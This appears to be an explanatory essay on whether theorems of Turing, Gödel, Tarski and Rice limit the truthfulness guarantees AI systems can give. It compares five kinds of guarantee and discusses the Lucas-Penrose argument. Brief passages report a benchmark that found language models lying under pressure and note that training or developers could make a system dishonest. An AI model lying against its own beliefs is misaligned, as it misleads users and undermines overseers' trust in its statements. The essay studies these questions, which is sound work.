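# Do undecidability results limit the truthfulness guarantees AI systems can give?

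## What would a guarantee of truthfulness promise?

A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no computer program answers every question in the class correctly. Between 1931 and 1953, Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski, Alan Turing and Henry Rice produced undecidability results, which prove that particular classes are undecidable, and related theorems about the limits of formal proof. Writers on artificial intelligence often cite this work as proof that nobody can guarantee that an AI system tells the truth. That claim is hard to assess because such a guarantee could be any of several promises. Some are far weaker than others, and a theorem that rules out the strongest may not rule out the rest.

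### Truthful and honest

An AI system is truthful if its statements are true, and honest if its statements match what it believes. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards of AI speech, put both properties as conditions on every statement S and added a third, for a system with no false beliefs:

- truthful: if the system states S, then S is true
- honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S
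- undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true

A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, since it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Honesty alone doesn't guarantee truthfulness. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A chatbot whose training data ended that summer might still believe the hypothesis is open. If it tells a user in December that nobody has proved the hypothesis, it is honest but wrong. If it instead says that a proof exists because its operator told it to exaggerate recent progress, its statement is true, but it is being dishonest because it doesn't believe what it says.

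Evans and colleagues judge that a fully truthful system is almost sure to be honest. This seems correct, because a system that contradicts its own beliefs stays truthful only if those beliefs are wrong every time. A system can much more easily be honest while saying something false, and a rule that demands only honesty may even encourage this. If training rewards both honesty and a particular false statement, a system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the statement.

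In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured models' beliefs separately from their statements. They gave a model a prompt with a reason to say something false, then asked it neutral questions about the same fact. They treated its consistent answer to the neutral questions as its belief, and counted a lie whenever its statement under pressure contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, greater training compute correlated with more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but with less honesty (−0.60).

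Whether such consistent answers amount to belief can be disputed, but the theorems of logic and computability do not depend on it. They concern a system's outputs and the facts, so the guarantee in question is one of truthfulness. Evans and colleagues point out that, under this definition, a system that never states anything is perfectly truthful. A useful guarantee must therefore also cover how often the system answers.

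### Programs, and whether they halt

Suppose an AI system's only job is to read the text of a computer program and say whether the program halts. A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow step by step without judgement. It halts if it eventually stops. For example, a program that only prints "hello" halts, while one whose only instruction is to return to the beginning runs forever.

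Those two are easy. A harder program goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, looks for two primes that add up to each, and stops at the first number that has no such pair. It halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false, since the conjecture says that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, that needs only 25 internal states. In September 2026 the model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker relative of the conjecture (reported by the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破*, 2026), but the original was still open, so nobody knew whether the 25-state machine halts. A similar machine with 744 states halts exactly if the Riemann hypothesis is false, and mathematicians have known since November 2026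 that it never halts.

A function is computable if some program calculates it correctly and halts on every input. Addition is an example. A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if one program answers every question in the class correctly. Questions of the form "Is n a prime number?" are decidable because a program can check whether any smaller number greater than 1 divides n, and this check always finishes.

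Decidability is a property of classes of questions. Any single yes-or-no question is trivially decidable, even whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, because either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" gives the right answer, though nobody may know which. Any finite collection of questions is decidable too, since a program could store all the answers in a table. A proof that a class is undecidable therefore does not by itself show that any particular question in it is unanswerable.

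### Five promises

The strongest promise the builder of the halting system could make is that the system will correctly answer "halts" or "runs forever" for every program anyone submits. Computer scientists call a procedure total if it always gives a definite answer, so the builder would be promising that the system is both total and truthful. If a computer program could do this, halting would be decidable.

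The builder could instead promise that the system will never give a false answer, but allow it to abstain, for example by answering "I don't know". A crude version is easy to build. The system runs the submitted program for a million steps, answers "halts" if the program has stopped by then, and otherwise abstains. It is never wrong, but it cannot identify even the most obvious endless loop. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) presents much better programs of this type. Each outputs HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN and specialises in one pattern of endless behaviour.

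In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) call a system "accurate" if it never gives a false answer, though it may abstain. In most evaluations of language models, accuracy is instead the share of questions a model gets right, and two models with similar scores can give false answers at very different rates. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its models on a test of factual questions. One was right on 22% and wrong on 26%, while the other was right on 24% and wrong on 75%, because the first abstained about half the time and the second almost never.

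A third, statistical promise is that the system errs on fewer than, say, 2% of questions drawn from a stated distribution, meaning a stated source of questions with stated frequencies. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, tested language models on 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition, asking whether each one halts on all inputs. About 66% of them do, so a system that always answers "halts" would have an error rate of 34% on this collection, and 100% on a collection of endless loops. GPT-5 did far better on the competition programs, but its errors clustered in programs that run several threads at once, so its error rate would presumably rise on a collection with more of those. The promise also doesn't cover questions picked to trip the system up, since these need not follow the distribution.

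Under the competition's scoring, a correct "halts" earns 2 points, an incorrect one loses 32, and "unknown" scores zero. If a system has probability p of being right, answering "halts" earns 2p − 32(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 32/34, or about 94%. Below that, the system does better to abstain. A related statistical promise is calibration, which means that the probabilities a system states match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, of the programs to which it gives an 80% chance of halting, about 80% halt.

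The builder could also promise correctness only within a stated subject or resource limit. If the question is whether a program halts within a million steps, a system can run it and check. That differs from asking whether the program ever halts, though for many purposes it may be the question that matters. Limiting the subject can allow a guarantee about the original question. Blanchard and colleagues settled whether each of 181,385,789 five-state Turing machines halts when started on a blank tape, covering every essentially different machine of that size. They proved that no such machine halts after more than 47,176,870 steps. A system can therefore run any five-state machine from a blank tape for that many steps, answer "runs forever" if it is still going, and always be correct. The proof required more than running the machines, since one enters its endless loop only after more than 5 ×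 10^51 steps, and 13 needed individual proofs.

Finally, the builder could promise a certificate with each answer, which is evidence that a simple program can check. The user then doesn't have to trust the algorithm that produced the answer. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) uses the greatest common divisor as an example. Given 21 and 15, an algorithm that goes back to Euclid returns 3, along with the equation 3 = 3 × 15 − 2 × 21. Anyone can check the equation and confirm that 3 divides both numbers. The equation shows that any other common divisor must also divide 3, so none is larger.

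For a program that halts, the number of steps it takes is a certificate, because a checker can run the program for that many steps. For a program that runs forever, the certificate has to be an argument, such as a description of a cycle that the program enters and cannot leave. Supplying such an argument is harder than giving the right answer. Sultan and colleagues found that when GPT-5 correctly answered that a program may run forever, its certificate passed the checker only 41% of the time.

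Certificates shift the need for trust to the checker. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar produced a proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that the following procedure always ends, whichever positive whole number it starts from: halve the number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add one, and repeat until you reach 1. The proof checker Lean and a second, independently written checker both accepted the proof, but it was wrong. Paulson (2026) explains in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the core that does the checking.

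The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines long, was checked more strictly. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran it through several checkers written in different programming languages, two of which have been proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. They followed four criteria from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena. Two of the criteria concern the statement rather than the proof, because a valid proof of a different claim would not establish the hypothesis: the formal sentence must express what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and it must be the sentence that the code proves.

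One guarantee can combine these promises. The five-state result, for example, is total within its limited subject and comes with a certificate, a computer-checked proof.

### Theories and proofs

The certificates mathematicians trust most are formal proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes these as arguments whose steps are so basic that a computer can verify each one. A formal proof belongs to a formal theory, which consists of an exact language, axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A machine must be able to recognise an axiom and a correct use of a rule. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule, and a theorem is the last statement of a proof.

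A toy theory illustrates the remaining vocabulary. Its language contains only the sentences "n is even" and "n is not even", for each whole number n. Its single axiom is "0 is even", and its single rule leads from "n is even" to "n + 2 is even". The proof that 4 is even has three lines.

This theory is sound because it proves nothing false. It is not complete, because a complete theory proves or disproves every sentence in its language, and this one proves neither "3 is even" nor "3 is not even". Adding the axiom "1 is not even" and a matching rule for odd numbers would complete it. If we add the axiom "1 is even" instead, the theory proves that every number is even. It is then complete, and it is also consistent, since it never proves both a sentence and its negation, but half of its theorems are false. Consistency is therefore much weaker than soundness, and an AI system that never contradicts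 itself may still be wrong about a great deal.

Evans and colleagues draw the parallel with AI systems directly. A system that answers halting questions is sound if it never errs, even if it sometimes abstains, and it is also complete if it answers every question correctly.

Serious mathematics needs richer theories, and the usual reference point is Peano arithmetic, the standard axiomatic theory of the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. Logicians can code the text of any program as a number, so "this program never halts" becomes a statement of arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic may or may not settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the theory of whole numbers with addition alone as an example of a substantial theory that is complete.

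Logicians also call a single statement undecidable in a theory if the theory proves neither it nor its negation. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing this with the undecidability of a whole class of questions. A statement that is undecidable in one theory can be a theorem of another.

### Why a list is easier than a test

Checking a proof is mechanical, but finding out whether a statement has a proof may be much harder. Suber calls the first task a test for proofhood and the second a test for theoremhood.

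A program can easily list all the theorems of a theory. It goes through every finite string of symbols, shortest first, checks whether the string is a proof, and prints the last line if it is. Every theorem eventually appears, so you could try to find out whether a particular statement is a theorem by watching the list. If the statement appears, you have your answer. If it hasn't appeared after a year, you have learned very little, because its shortest proof may be longer than any string the program has checked. This is true however long you wait, so a statement's absence from the list so far never shows that it isn't a theorem.

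The same goes for halting. A program can list every program that halts by running the first one for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on, and printing the name of each one that stops. But if the Goldbach machine is not on the list yet, that does not show that it will never halt.

If one program lists the members of a class and another lists everything outside it, running both programs gives a test for membership, since each item must eventually appear on one list or the other. A consistent and complete theory has a test for theoremhood for this reason, because either a statement or its negation eventually appears in the list of theorems. Turing's work showed that some classes can be listed by a program but have no such test.

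### Who vouches for the promise

Whether a system keeps a promise is a separate question from whether anyone has good reason to think it does. Panigrahy and Sharan call a system trusted by a group of people if those people assume that it never gives a false answer. A system that never gives a false answer can still lack this trust if nobody has the tools to verify its record, and people can trust a system that does give false answers.

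The system might state or prove that it never states a falsehood. That claim is another of the system's own statements, so it needs the same scrutiny as the rest.

The builder is in a better position because they choose what to build. Anyone who writes the million-step halting system described above can show in two sentences that it never gives a false answer. The builder has to find one system that is both useful and simple enough to reason about.

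An outside verifier may have to judge any system submitted to it. Evans and colleagues think the honesty of an arbitrary AI system would be very difficult to evaluate, partly because a developer who wanted the system to be able to lie could make it hard to interpret. They suggest certifying only types of system whose honesty is easier to establish. Truthfulness raises a similar problem even when the verifier can read all the code. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards, printing "2 + 2 = 4" for each one that is a sum of two primes and "2 + 2 = 5" if it ever finds one that is not. This program is truthful if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. A verifier would have to settle the conjecture before ruling on the program, unless the verifier was allowed to refuse to certify hard cases.

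## What do the theorems of Turing, Gödel, Tarski and Rice rule out?

Someone may yet discover whether the Goldbach machine halts. Turing's 1936 theorem is about what a single program can do for all machines, so no discovery about particular machines could overturn it. Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem five years earlier, but it follows from Turing's in a few lines, so Turing's is the easier place to start.

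### A program that does the opposite

Turing's theorem is that for every program H there are a program P and an input x such that H does not correctly answer whether P halts on x. H may give the wrong answer, abstain, or never answer. The case on which it fails depends on H. No single case makes every program fail, because any one question taken alone is decidable.

To prove the theorem, take any candidate H and use it as a part of a new program D. The text of a program is a string of characters, so a program can take another program's text, or its own, as input. Given the text of a program P, D works as follows:

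1. It runs H on the question whether P halts when its input is its own text.
2. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
3. If H answers anything else, including "I don't know", D enters an endless loop.

Suppose D runs on its own text. If H answers "halts", D enters the loop, so H is wrong. If H answers "runs forever", D stops, so H is wrong. If H abstains, D enters the loop, and if H never answers, D keeps waiting, so in both cases D never stops. A system that never gives a false answer about halting must therefore leave unanswered the question of whether D halts on its own text, although the right answer is "runs forever".

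The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives the more common version, a proof by contradiction that assumes a program can answer every halting question correctly. Letting H abstain barely lengthens the proof, and it yields a specific truth that a truthful H misses.

The builder of H could add a rule that answers "runs forever" whenever the question is about D. Each such rule fixes one case but produces a different program, H′, and the same method then builds a D′ that H′ gets wrong or leaves unanswered.

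The proof assumes only that H is a program. Gödel, Alonzo Church and Turing each proposed a definition of what a mechanical procedure can calculate, and the definitions turned out to be equivalent. The Church–Turing thesis, which says that these definitions cover every possible mechanical procedure, is not a theorem. The logician Emil Post (1944) wrote in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems* that these methods "seem to be the only instruments at man's disposal". Applying the proof to AI systems doesn't require the thesis, because a language model running on a computer, with its random choices fixed in advance, is a program by any of the definitions.

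Turing's theorem also limits certificates that a program runs forever. A program can list all the programs that halt. If another could list all those that run forever, the two lists together would make halting decidable, so no program can list them. But if a checker never accepted a bad certificate, and accepted some certificate for every program that runs forever, a program could produce that list by running the checker on all possible certificates. So for any reliable checker, some programs run forever but have no certificate that it would accept.

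Some questions about programs are harder than Turing's, which is whether a program halts on a given input. In the software competition that Sultan and colleagues used, the task is to determine whether a program halts on all inputs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no program could decide this in general, even if it had a method for answering every question of Turing's kind.

### A truth left unsaid

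If a theory never proved a falsehood, and proved or disproved every statement about whether a program halts, we could use it to write a program that decides whether any given program halts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains how in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*. To find out whether a program P halts, the deciding program would go through all the theory's proofs, shortest first, until it found one that ends in "P halts" or "P never halts". It would eventually find one because the theory settles every such statement, and the conclusion would be true because the theory proves no falsehoods. Turing showed that no program can decide halting, so no such theory exists.

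This gives a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that assumes soundness. If a theory is sound, a program can check its proofs, and its language can express every statement of the form "program P halts", then its language contains a sentence that the theory neither proves nor disproves.

Addition and multiplication of whole numbers are enough to meet the condition about language, so it does not apply only to theories about computers. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem via Undecidability of the Halting Problem* sketches why. For any Turing machine and any input, there is a formula that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and logical symbols. The formula is true of some whole number if and only if the machine accepts the input, meaning that it halts with the answer "yes". That number encodes a record of the machine's run.

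Theories that cannot express this much may be complete. Tarski showed that the standard theory of the real numbers, with addition and multiplication, is complete and decidable, and so is Euclidean geometry. Although the whole numbers are among the real numbers, the language of the theory of the real numbers cannot single them out, so it cannot describe the run of a machine.

Gödel's own proof constructs a particular sentence that the theory cannot settle. An informal version of it works for any system S that makes statements. Consider this sentence:

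> S will never assert this sentence.

If S asserts the sentence, the sentence is false. A truthful S therefore never asserts it, which makes it true. So there is at least one true sentence that a truthful system never asserts.

Denying the sentence also leads S to state a falsehood. To deny it is to claim that S will at some point assert it. If S never does, the denial is false, and if S does, the sentence it asserts is false. So S will state something false if it has to answer yes or no to every question. If it can stay silent on this one, it can remain truthful, and it seems to lose little by doing so.

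The words "this sentence" may look like a cheat. The philosopher W. V. Quine found a way to do without them, and it works here too:

> "Yields a sentence that S never asserts when appended to its own quotation" yields a sentence that S never asserts when appended to its own quotation.

This describes a sentence by giving instructions for making it: write the phrase in quotation marks, then write the phrase again. Following them reproduces the original sentence.

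Gödel achieved the same effect in arithmetic by giving every sentence a code number. The diagonalization lemma states that for any property of numbers the theory's language can express, one can mechanically construct a sentence D such that the theory proves that D holds if and only if D's code number has the property. Gödel chose the property "the sentence with this code number has no proof in this theory", which arithmetic can express because a program can check proofs. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out that the lemma shows only that D and the statement about its code number are true or false together, not that D is about itself.

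Gödel's theorem shows that each theory of this kind has some sentence that it cannot settle. It does not show that there are truths nobody can prove, though people often read it that way. Another theory can prove the unsettled sentence, if only by adding it to the original axioms. The extended theory will then have an unsettled sentence of its own, as long as it is still sound and a program can still recognise its axioms.

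Some of the missing truths were not constructed by logicians to be unprovable. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved that every sequence of a certain kind eventually reaches 0, even though its numbers may at first grow enormously. His proof used methods that go beyond Peano arithmetic, and in 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove the theorem. A system that asserted only what Peano arithmetic proves would therefore have to abstain on Goodstein's theorem, even though mathematicians know it is true.

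### Defining truth

Tarski's theorem is about definitions, so it applies even where no program is involved. A formula of arithmetic with one free variable picks out a set of numbers. For example, "x = y + y for some y" picks out the even numbers. Sentences of arithmetic can be given code numbers, and Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the codes of the true ones. Every formula T(x) in the language of arithmetic misclassifies at least one sentence of that language.

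The proof applies the diagonalization lemma to the property "T does not hold of x", which gives a sentence L that is true if and only if T does not hold of L's code. If T holds of the code, L is false, so T applies to a false sentence. If T does not hold of the code, L is true, so T fails to apply to a true sentence. If T expressed truth, L would be a version of the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, state the theorem for every structure that satisfies the axioms of Peano arithmetic, not only for the ordinary whole numbers.

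If S is a program, arithmetic can express "S asserts the sentence with code x". We can therefore construct an arithmetical sentence that is true if and only if S never asserts it. If S is truthful, this sentence is true and S never asserts it. If arithmetic could also express "the sentence with code x is true", the same construction would produce a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true. This is a contradiction, so arithmetic cannot express truth in arithmetic.

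Arithmetic can define many sets that no program can test for membership. Examples include the set of programs that halt and the set of programs that run forever, and no program can even list the second set. The set of true arithmetic statements is more complex than any set that arithmetic can define.

Incompleteness follows because arithmetic can define the set of a theory's theorems but not the set of arithmetical truths, so the two sets differ. If the theory is sound, it must therefore leave some truths unproved. Gödel came to incompleteness this way in 1930, while trying to prove the consistency of a stronger part of mathematics. He then worked to remove the notion of truth from his proof, because some philosophers around him in Vienna distrusted that notion. The argument that uses truth is shorter, but it doesn't identify any particular truth that the theory fails to prove.

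Tarski's theorem rules out defining truth for a whole language inside that same language. Arithmetic can define truth for limited classes of its own sentences. Set theory, whose language is richer, can define truth for all of arithmetic, though not for all of set theory. So someone can specify exactly what it means for an AI system's arithmetical statements to be true, as long as they write the specification in a stronger language. The theorem doesn't apply directly to English, because English is not a formal language.

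Replacing yes-or-no answers with probabilities doesn't by itself avoid the problem. Mercier and colleagues examine a 1982 framework in which Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. If arithmetic could define this assignment, "x has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. So arithmetic cannot define the assignment, and no program can calculate it even approximately. A system could still give probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 to sentences it has not settled.

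### Questions about what a program does

Rice's theorem extends Turing's result from halting to almost any question about what programs do. A behavioural property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Correctly adding any two numbers is a behavioural property, but having more than a thousand lines is not, and neither is halting within a million steps, since two programs can give the same outputs at different speeds. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

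The proof shows that such a test would decide halting:

1. Let N be a program that runs forever on every input and so never outputs anything. Suppose that N lacks the property. (If N has it, use the opposite property, since a test for one is also a test for the other.)
2. Choose some program A that has the property.
3. To find out whether a program P halts on an input x, write a new program Q. Whatever input Q receives, it first runs P on x and ignores the result. If P ever stops, Q then does whatever A would do with Q's own input.
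4. Apply the test to Q, without running it.

If P halts on x, Q gives the same outputs as A and so has the property. If P runs forever, Q never outputs anything, like N, and so lacks the property. Testing Q for the property would therefore determine whether P halts on x, which no program can do in every case.

For example, let Q be a program that runs another program P and then prints "2 + 2 = 5" if P halts. Q prints a falsehood if and only if P halts. The Goldbach program, which prints "2 + 2 = 5" if it finds a counterexample to the conjecture, works in much the same way.

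Requiring every program to halt would not remove the difficulty. Suppose Q instead takes a number n as input and runs P for n steps. It prints "2 + 2 = 5" if P has stopped by then, and "2 + 2 = 4" otherwise. This version halts on every input, and running it shows what it prints for a given n. But it prints a true equation for every n if and only if P never halts. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that a general test for questions about a program's whole set of outputs is impossible, even for programs that halt on every input.

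Rice also showed that if a behavioural property belongs to the program that never outputs anything, but not to every program, no program can even list exactly the programs that have it. "Never prints a false equation" is such a property, because a silent program has it. A program can, however, list the programs that do print a false equation, in the same way as it lists those that halt.

Rice's theorem rules out only a general method. Rice remarked in the same paper that "of course there will exist special methods for particular functions". A program that prints "2 + 2 = 4" and stops is plainly truthful, and the theorem does not rule out proving that a much longer program is truthful too.

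### Forgiving errors about endless programs

Perhaps total systems fail only because they have to answer questions about programs that run forever, and those answers may never be found. If false answers about such programs were allowed, perhaps a system could always answer.

The input to what Aaronson called the consistent guessing problem is a program that may accept, reject or run forever. If the program accepts or rejects, the guesser must say which. If it runs forever, the guesser may answer "accepts" or "rejects", but must still answer. No program can solve this problem, because any program that always gives one of the two answers is wrong about some program that halts.

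The proof is simpler than Turing's. Let C be a program that always answers "accepts" or "rejects". Let E be a program that takes the text of a program as input, runs C to predict what that program does when given its own text, and then rejects if C answers "accepts" and accepts if C answers "rejects". Since C always answers, E always halts. When E is run on its own text, it halts, so C had to be right about it. But E does the opposite of what C answered, so C is wrong. Aaronson set the problem in an undergraduate exam, and at least half the students solved it. A similar argument appears in a 1967 textbook by Stephen Kleene.

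Anyone can expose the system's error in this proof by running E until it stops. Even a judge who penalises a halting system only for mistakes exposed this way will eventually catch any system that always answers, given the right question. Such systems fail because they must answer every question and also be accurate about programs that do halt.

The result also strengthens Gödel's theorem. The version derived from halting assumes that the theory is sound, but a theory can be consistent without being sound. If we take a consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic and add the axiom that the original theory is inconsistent, the extended theory is still consistent, because the original theory cannot prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem). The new axiom, however, is false. Aaronson calls such theories self-hating. Gödel's original argument does not rule out that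 a theory could become complete by proving falsehoods like this one.

J. Barkley Rosser closed that gap in 1936. He replaced Gödel's sentence with one that amounts to "For every proof of this sentence, there is a shorter disproof", and showed that a consistent theory of the relevant kind can neither prove nor disprove it. If the theory proved the sentence, it would also prove that a shorter disproof exists, and there are only finitely many shorter strings to check. If one of them is a disproof, the theory is inconsistent because it both proves and disproves the sentence. If none of them is, the theory can verify this, which contradicts its proof that a shorter disproof exists. A similar argument applies if the theory disproves the sentence.

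Consistent guessing gives the same conclusion without constructing a special sentence. Suppose that a theory is consistent and complete, and can trace any program's run step by step. We could then guess what a program does by searching the theory's proofs until one proves or disproves "this program accepts". Completeness guarantees that the search ends. If the program accepts, the theory can prove this by tracing the run, and it cannot also prove the opposite because it is consistent. The same holds if the program rejects. The search would therefore be a consistent guesser, which no program can be. So even a system guaranteed only to be consistent, rather than truthful, could not settle every question of arithmetic by proof.

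Consistent guessing is also strictly easier than the halting problem. A program with access to correct answers about halting could guess consistently, because it could check that another program halts before running it. Jessica Taylor (2024), in *the consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*, proved that the reverse fails, because no single method of deciding halting works with every possible consistent guesser. Andrew Drucker had proved this earlier.

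Taylor's argument is about programs that can consult a guesser while they run. An ordinary program can list the ones that halt whichever guesser they consult. If a guesser could always replace correct halting answers, an ordinary program could also list the programs that halt when they consult those answers. A program with access to the halting answers could then decide which programs of its own kind halt, and a diagonal argument like Turing's shows that it cannot. So there is a task easier than the one in Turing's theorem that no total program can do.

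### Finding the truth that a system misses

Any program that lists only truths of arithmetic leaves some out. Post's work shows that we can calculate one of the missing truths from the program.

We can number all programs in a fixed order. Some truths of arithmetic encode statements of the form "program n never outputs n". Given a program that lists only truths, we can write a filter that finds every sentence of this form in the list and outputs its n. The filter is also a program, so it has a number, m.

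The filter outputs m exactly when the sentence "program m never outputs m" is on the list. Program m is the filter, so if the sentence were on the list, program m would output m and the sentence would be false. The list contains only truths, so the sentence is not on it. The filter therefore never outputs m, and the sentence is true.

The same mechanical method finds m for every such list. Logicians call a set productive if a method like this can take any listable part of the set and calculate a member that the part leaves out. Post's 1944 paper contains the central idea. He considered the set of numbers n that the nth program does not list, and observed that this set differs from the nth program's list on whether n is included.

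The builder of a truthful system can add the missing sentence, and the larger system will still be truthful. The method then calculates a truth that the larger system misses. The builder can repeat this indefinitely without adding a falsehood, but will never have all the truths of arithmetic.

Post drew a bolder conclusion from this kind of argument. In a 1941 paper, which Inference quotes, he wrote that a machine would never give a complete logic, because "once the machine is made we could prove a theorem it does not prove". Calculating m lets us write down the missing sentence, but to prove it we also need a reason to think that everything on the list is true. If the list contains even one falsehood, the sentence about m may be on the list and false.

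### Which promises survive

Arguments about AI can confuse missing a truth with asserting a falsehood. Majumdar (2026) argues in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* that sufficiently expressive reasoning systems always leave some logical tasks unresolved. The argument uses Rosser's and Tarski's theorems, along with Löb's theorem on what a theory can prove about its own proofs. The conclusion is right for a system that reasons within a consistent formal theory, but such a system can leave a task unresolved by abstaining, without stating anything false.

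The theorems also don't show how often such tasks come up. Majumdar measures a system's capability by the probability that it solves a task drawn from a fixed distribution, and the tasks that the theorems rule out might make up half of that distribution or a billionth of it. His paper's main result, that improvements must eventually shrink towards zero as systems expand, doesn't depend on the theorems. It follows from the assumption that larger systems keep every ability of smaller ones, because a probability that never falls and cannot exceed 1 must level off, either at 1 or below it.

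The theorems do not rule out statistical guarantees. For any fixed distribution over written questions, some finite collection of questions accounts for at least 99% of the probability. A program could store the right answers to those and abstain on the rest, so a program with an error rate below 1% always exists, even if nobody knows which answers to store. The million-step halting system is already an example of a program that abstains safely.

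The table compares each result with the five promises a builder might make. "Possible" means that the theorem does not rule out the promise, which may still be hard to keep.

| Result | Always answers, never wrong | Never wrong, may abstain | Few errors on a stated distribution | Right within a stated subject or limit | Certificate with each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting theorem | Ruled out for halting questions | Possible, but misses some endless programs | Possible | Possible, e.g. halting within a million steps | Possible, but not for every endless program |
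| First incompleteness theorem | Ruled out for arithmetic | Possible, but misses some truths | Possible | Possible, e.g. Euclidean geometry | Possible, but no one theory proves every truth |
| Tarski's theorem | Ruled out for arithmetic, which cannot even define the set of right answers | Possible | Possible | Possible, e.g. limited classes of sentences | Possible, but not for every truth |
| Rice's theorem | Ruled out for any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack | Possible | Possible | Possible, e.g. for particular programs | Possible, but not for every program |
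| Consistent guessing | Ruled out even if errors about endless programs don't count | Possible | Possible | Possible, e.g. programs known to halt | Possible for every program that halts |
| Productive sets | Ruled out for arithmetic | Possible, but one can calculate a truth that the system misses | Possible | Possible where the subject is decidable | Possible, but one can calculate a truth without a certificate |

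## Do Gödel's theorems show that minds are not machines?

If people could always prove a theorem that a given machine cannot, as Post thought, then no machine could do everything a human mind does. The philosopher John Lucas argued for this conclusion in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose defended versions of it in 1989 and 1994. Both argued against mechanism, the view that the mind is a machine, or at least that some program could produce everything a mind can. Most logicians who have examined the arguments think they fail, though they disagree about where. Arguments about AI that rest on the same theorems can fail at the same steps.

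### What Turing and Gödel concluded

Turing answered an argument of this kind in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947. The argument was that a machine built to settle mathematical questions must sometimes fail to answer, whereas a mathematician would look for new methods and eventually find one that works. Turing thought this was unfair to the machine, because mathematicians make mistakes when they try new methods and the machine should be allowed to make some too. He said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). He added that the theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that is not claimed to be infallible.

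Taken literally, the remark goes beyond what he had proved, because his theorem allows an infallible program that sometimes abstains. Panigrahy and Sharan's 2025 theorem is a closer match, since it concerns systems that people also trust never to be wrong.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) returned to what he called the mathematical objection. He accepted that every machine answers some questions wrongly or not at all, but pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. A person who spots a machine's failure has also outdone only that machine, since some cleverer machine could have answered the question.

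Gödel's own conclusion leaves open whether minds are machines. In a lecture on 26 December 1951, he argued that at least one of two claims must be true. The first is that the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* quotes him. The second is that some problems about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no human could ever settle them by any method of proof, not just that one particular theory leaves them open.

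Suppose that some program lists exactly the mathematical statements that people could ever prove, and that people can prove only truths. Post's method then gives a true sentence of the form "program m never outputs m" that is not on the list. People cannot prove this sentence, and they cannot disprove it because it is true. Logicians can translate it into a statement about a polynomial equation, so if the mind is a machine of this kind, some problem about a polynomial equation is absolutely unsolvable.

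Gödel himself favoured the first possibility, but he did not claim to have proved it. In two 2018 papers, the philosopher Peter Koellner set out exact principles about truth and about what people can in principle prove. Gödel's "either/or" follows from these principles, but neither half of it can be proved or refuted from them.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, set out to prove the first half. His argument has six steps:

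1. A machine works by fixed rules from fixed starting assumptions, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal theory T.
2. If the machine is an adequate model of a mind, T is consistent and includes basic arithmetic.
3. T therefore has a Gödel sentence G, which it cannot prove.
4. A human mind can see that G is true.
5. So the mind can do something that the machine cannot, and the mind is not that machine.
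6. The same argument works against any other machine, so the mind is not a machine.

In the first step, Lucas allows a machine to choose at random which theorem to prove next, as long as every option is a valid inference.

Lucas argues that adding G to the machine's axioms does not help, because the new machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. A machine that adds Gödel sentences automatically, without end, also has one. He describes the dispute as a game in which his opponent first specifies a machine that is supposed to match the mind, and Lucas then finds its Gödel sentence. He gives Turing the same answer, that he does not have to beat all machines at once because a mind that is a machine must be one particular machine.

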